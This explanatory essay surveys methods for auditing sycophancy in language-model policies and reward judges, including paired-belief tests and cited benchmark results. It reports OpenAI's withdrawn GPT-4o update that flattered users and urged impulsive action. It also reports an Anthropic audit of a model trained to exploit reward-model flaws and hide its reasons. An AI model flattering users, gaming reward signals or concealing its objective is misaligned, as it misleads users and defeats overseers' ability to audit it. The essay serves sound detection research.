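*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. A model that confirms a user's belief that 18 − 12 = 5 is agreeing sycophantically, while confirming a belief that the answer is 6 is genuine agreement. "You are fantastic" is praise whether or not the user is right. An auditor can find praise by searching the outputs, but must know the right answer to tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

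Even that may not be enough. Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics help against a cold and adds that they probably don't. The policy replies, "You're right, antibiotics don't work on viruses." This is polite and correct, and no amount of rereading will show whether the policy would have written "You're right" to someone with the opposite belief. A paired test can show this:

1. Write two versions of a question with a known answer. In one the user believes the right answer, and in the other a wrong one.
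2. To test the policy, have it answer both versions and check whether its conclusion follows the user's belief.
3. To test the judge, take one correct and one incorrect answer, leave their text alone, and have the judge score both under each version of the question.

Testing the policy shows whether it has learned to pander, and testing the judge shows whether pandering pays. Here are some invented scores from a judge:

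| Answer | User believes antibiotics help | User believes they don't |
|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics help" (wrong) | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| "Antibiotics don't help" (right) | 7.4 | 8.5 |

This judge prefers the right answer whether or not the user agrees with the wrong one, so counting only verdicts would reveal no sycophancy. But the user's agreement raises the wrong answer's score by 2.7 points and shrinks the right answer's lead from 4.4 points to 0.6. A slightly warmer tone or better layout could then make the wrong answer win.

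Some of the shift may be legitimate. A user with a mistaken belief needs to hear why it is mistaken, so a correct answer with no explanation may deserve a lower score. An auditor can check this with a third version in which the opinion belongs to someone else, such as a neighbor. The mistake still needs correcting, but agreeing with it would no longer please the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) makes a similar comparison by presenting the same story as a third party's or as the user's own. In its example, a model called a juror's conduct unethical when the juror was an unnamed narrator, but softened the criticism when the juror was the user.

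### Judges that reward agreement

Fein and colleagues ran a version of the paired test on their five reward models. They tested each model only on questions where it had scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. A model unaffected by the user's opinion would therefore score the user's answer highest whenever that answer was right and never when it was wrong.

| Reward model | Chooses the user's answer when it is right | Chooses the user's answer when it is wrong |
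|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |

The last two rows show why the test needs both versions. When tested only with wrong user opinions, AllenAI-Llama-8B and DeBERTa look about equally sycophantic. But DeBERTa also abandoned the right answer in about 40% of cases when the user had suggested it, so much of its failure seems to come from any added opinion disrupting its scores. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never did this, so its errors more likely come from deference to the user.

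These models write no critiques. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 11 judges that generate text along with seven scalar ones. They took pairs of answers that people had compared and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both, removing a feature such as flattery from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the better answer was still better. The table gives the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong, for a selection of the judges:

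| Judge | After length edits | After sycophancy edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 9.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 14.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 39.7% |
| Auto-J-13B (trained as a judge) | 73.8% | 50.3% |

Length edits did more damage than sycophancy edits for 17 of the 18 judges. But the rewriter had to preserve each answer's content, so the sycophancy edits probably tested flattery and agreeable phrasing more than agreement with false claims. The result therefore doesn't show that sycophancy is the smaller problem.

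The rates for the best judges also overstate the bias, because some verdicts would change after any edit. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, the edits made 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the figures were 1,087 and 118, so the edits clearly made it less accurate.

The benchmark scores only verdicts, and no published study seems to measure how often critiques list agreement or flattery as a reason for a higher score. If judges mostly disclose reasons that look respectable, they will rarely write that an answer scored higher because it flattered the user. They are more likely to write that it is "supportive" or "respects the user's perspective", which can also describe a good answer.

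Sometimes these words come from the rubric. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) turned values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony into grading rubrics. They trained a small Llama model against rubrics that emphasized a value and, separately, against rubrics that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, since randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. A critique that credits an inappropriately agreeable answer for its empathy may still be entirely faithful, and the auditor would have to question the rubric instead.

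A separate judge can also read the outputs with a narrower question. *FIGS* (2026) had a judge score sycophancy separately from whether the reply acknowledged what the user was going through, so a kind but honest reply need not count as sycophantic. On a held-out test set, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for acknowledgment, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge is useful for finding outputs to read but not accurate enough to settle individual cases.

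Such scores can also make it hard to tell length gaming from sycophancy. In an audit of Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that longer replies received higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.55 where users appealed to authority. Length may have biased the judges, or the longer replies may have contained more flattery. Where users sought validation for their egos, the correlation was slightly negative because the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive, which a length penalty would not discourage.

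Looking inside the judge also seems to work better for length. When Fein and colleagues removed a single direction associated with length from the DeBERTa model's internal activity, the correlation between length and score on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For sycophancy, they found no such edit that reduced agreement with wrong opinions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Liu and colleagues trained a less sycophantic policy with BiasReducer, but they relied on another model's sycophancy ratings, a different measure from the paired test.

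### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch evaluation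 for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

Only the people who read the outputs gave a warning, and they didn't identify the exploit. This is consistent with how hard sycophancy is to recognize in a single answer, which may just look warm. A paired test might have quantified the testers' unease, but we can't know whether that would have stopped the launch.

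The episode also shows the limits of checking a reward against human preferences, because users' approval was part of the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for validating answers depends on who is asked. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, chose the more validating of two answers 23 percentage points more often than the less validating one. In a dataset from five countries, annotators chose the less validating answer more often, by 2 points.

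OpenAI's account doesn't mention judge critiques, so it gives no direct evidence about them. A thumbs-up comes without an explanation, so critiques could not have shown why that signal favored an answer. If the main reward signal had come with critiques, sycophantic answers might have received unfavorable ones while still earning a high total reward. So when a reward combines several signals, an auditor should look for outputs with a high total reward and an unfavorable critique.

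### Four teams and a model with a hidden objective

Also in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, described a blind test of auditors at Anthropic. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and trained it not to reveal why it did so. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. The researchers call this sycophancy toward reward models, which is different from pandering to users.

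Four teams who knew none of this looked for concerning behavior and its cause:

| Team | Access | What led to the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | A sparse-autoencoder feature for flaws in reward models | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Strange behaviors, then the same kind of feature | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Conversations with the model, then keyword searches of the data | 10 |
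| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of one set of training data. Sparse autoencoders helped, but they were applied to the policy, not a judge. Marks and colleagues later found that ordinary semantic search could have replaced Team 1's autoencoder. Team 3 never used the weights. It wrote the opening words of a hidden plan for the model to continue, and the continuations mentioned reward models and a study of their flaws.

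Access to the training data seems to have mattered most, but the four teams also differed in members and working hours, so the comparison doesn't prove it. The game was also easier than most real audits, because the data contained documents that described the flaws outright. With ordinary reward hacking, there may be no such documents.

The teams with data access also received about 10,000 high-reward samples, the top-scoring quarter of the examples from reinforcement learning. These gave Team 3 a second way to find the documents, because the same fictional person's name appeared in both. The researchers regard this as an accident of their setup. Team 4 could only generate new outputs, which can show that a model has odd habits without showing what connects them, and it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors.

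No team had critiques from a judge. If the simulated reward model had written faithful critiques, they might have mentioned the chocolate and exposed individual flaws sooner. But a critique explains why a judge gave a score, not why the policy wrote the answer, so the auditors would still have had to infer the general objective. The model also exploited five flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, and a faithful critique from the training run could not have cited those.
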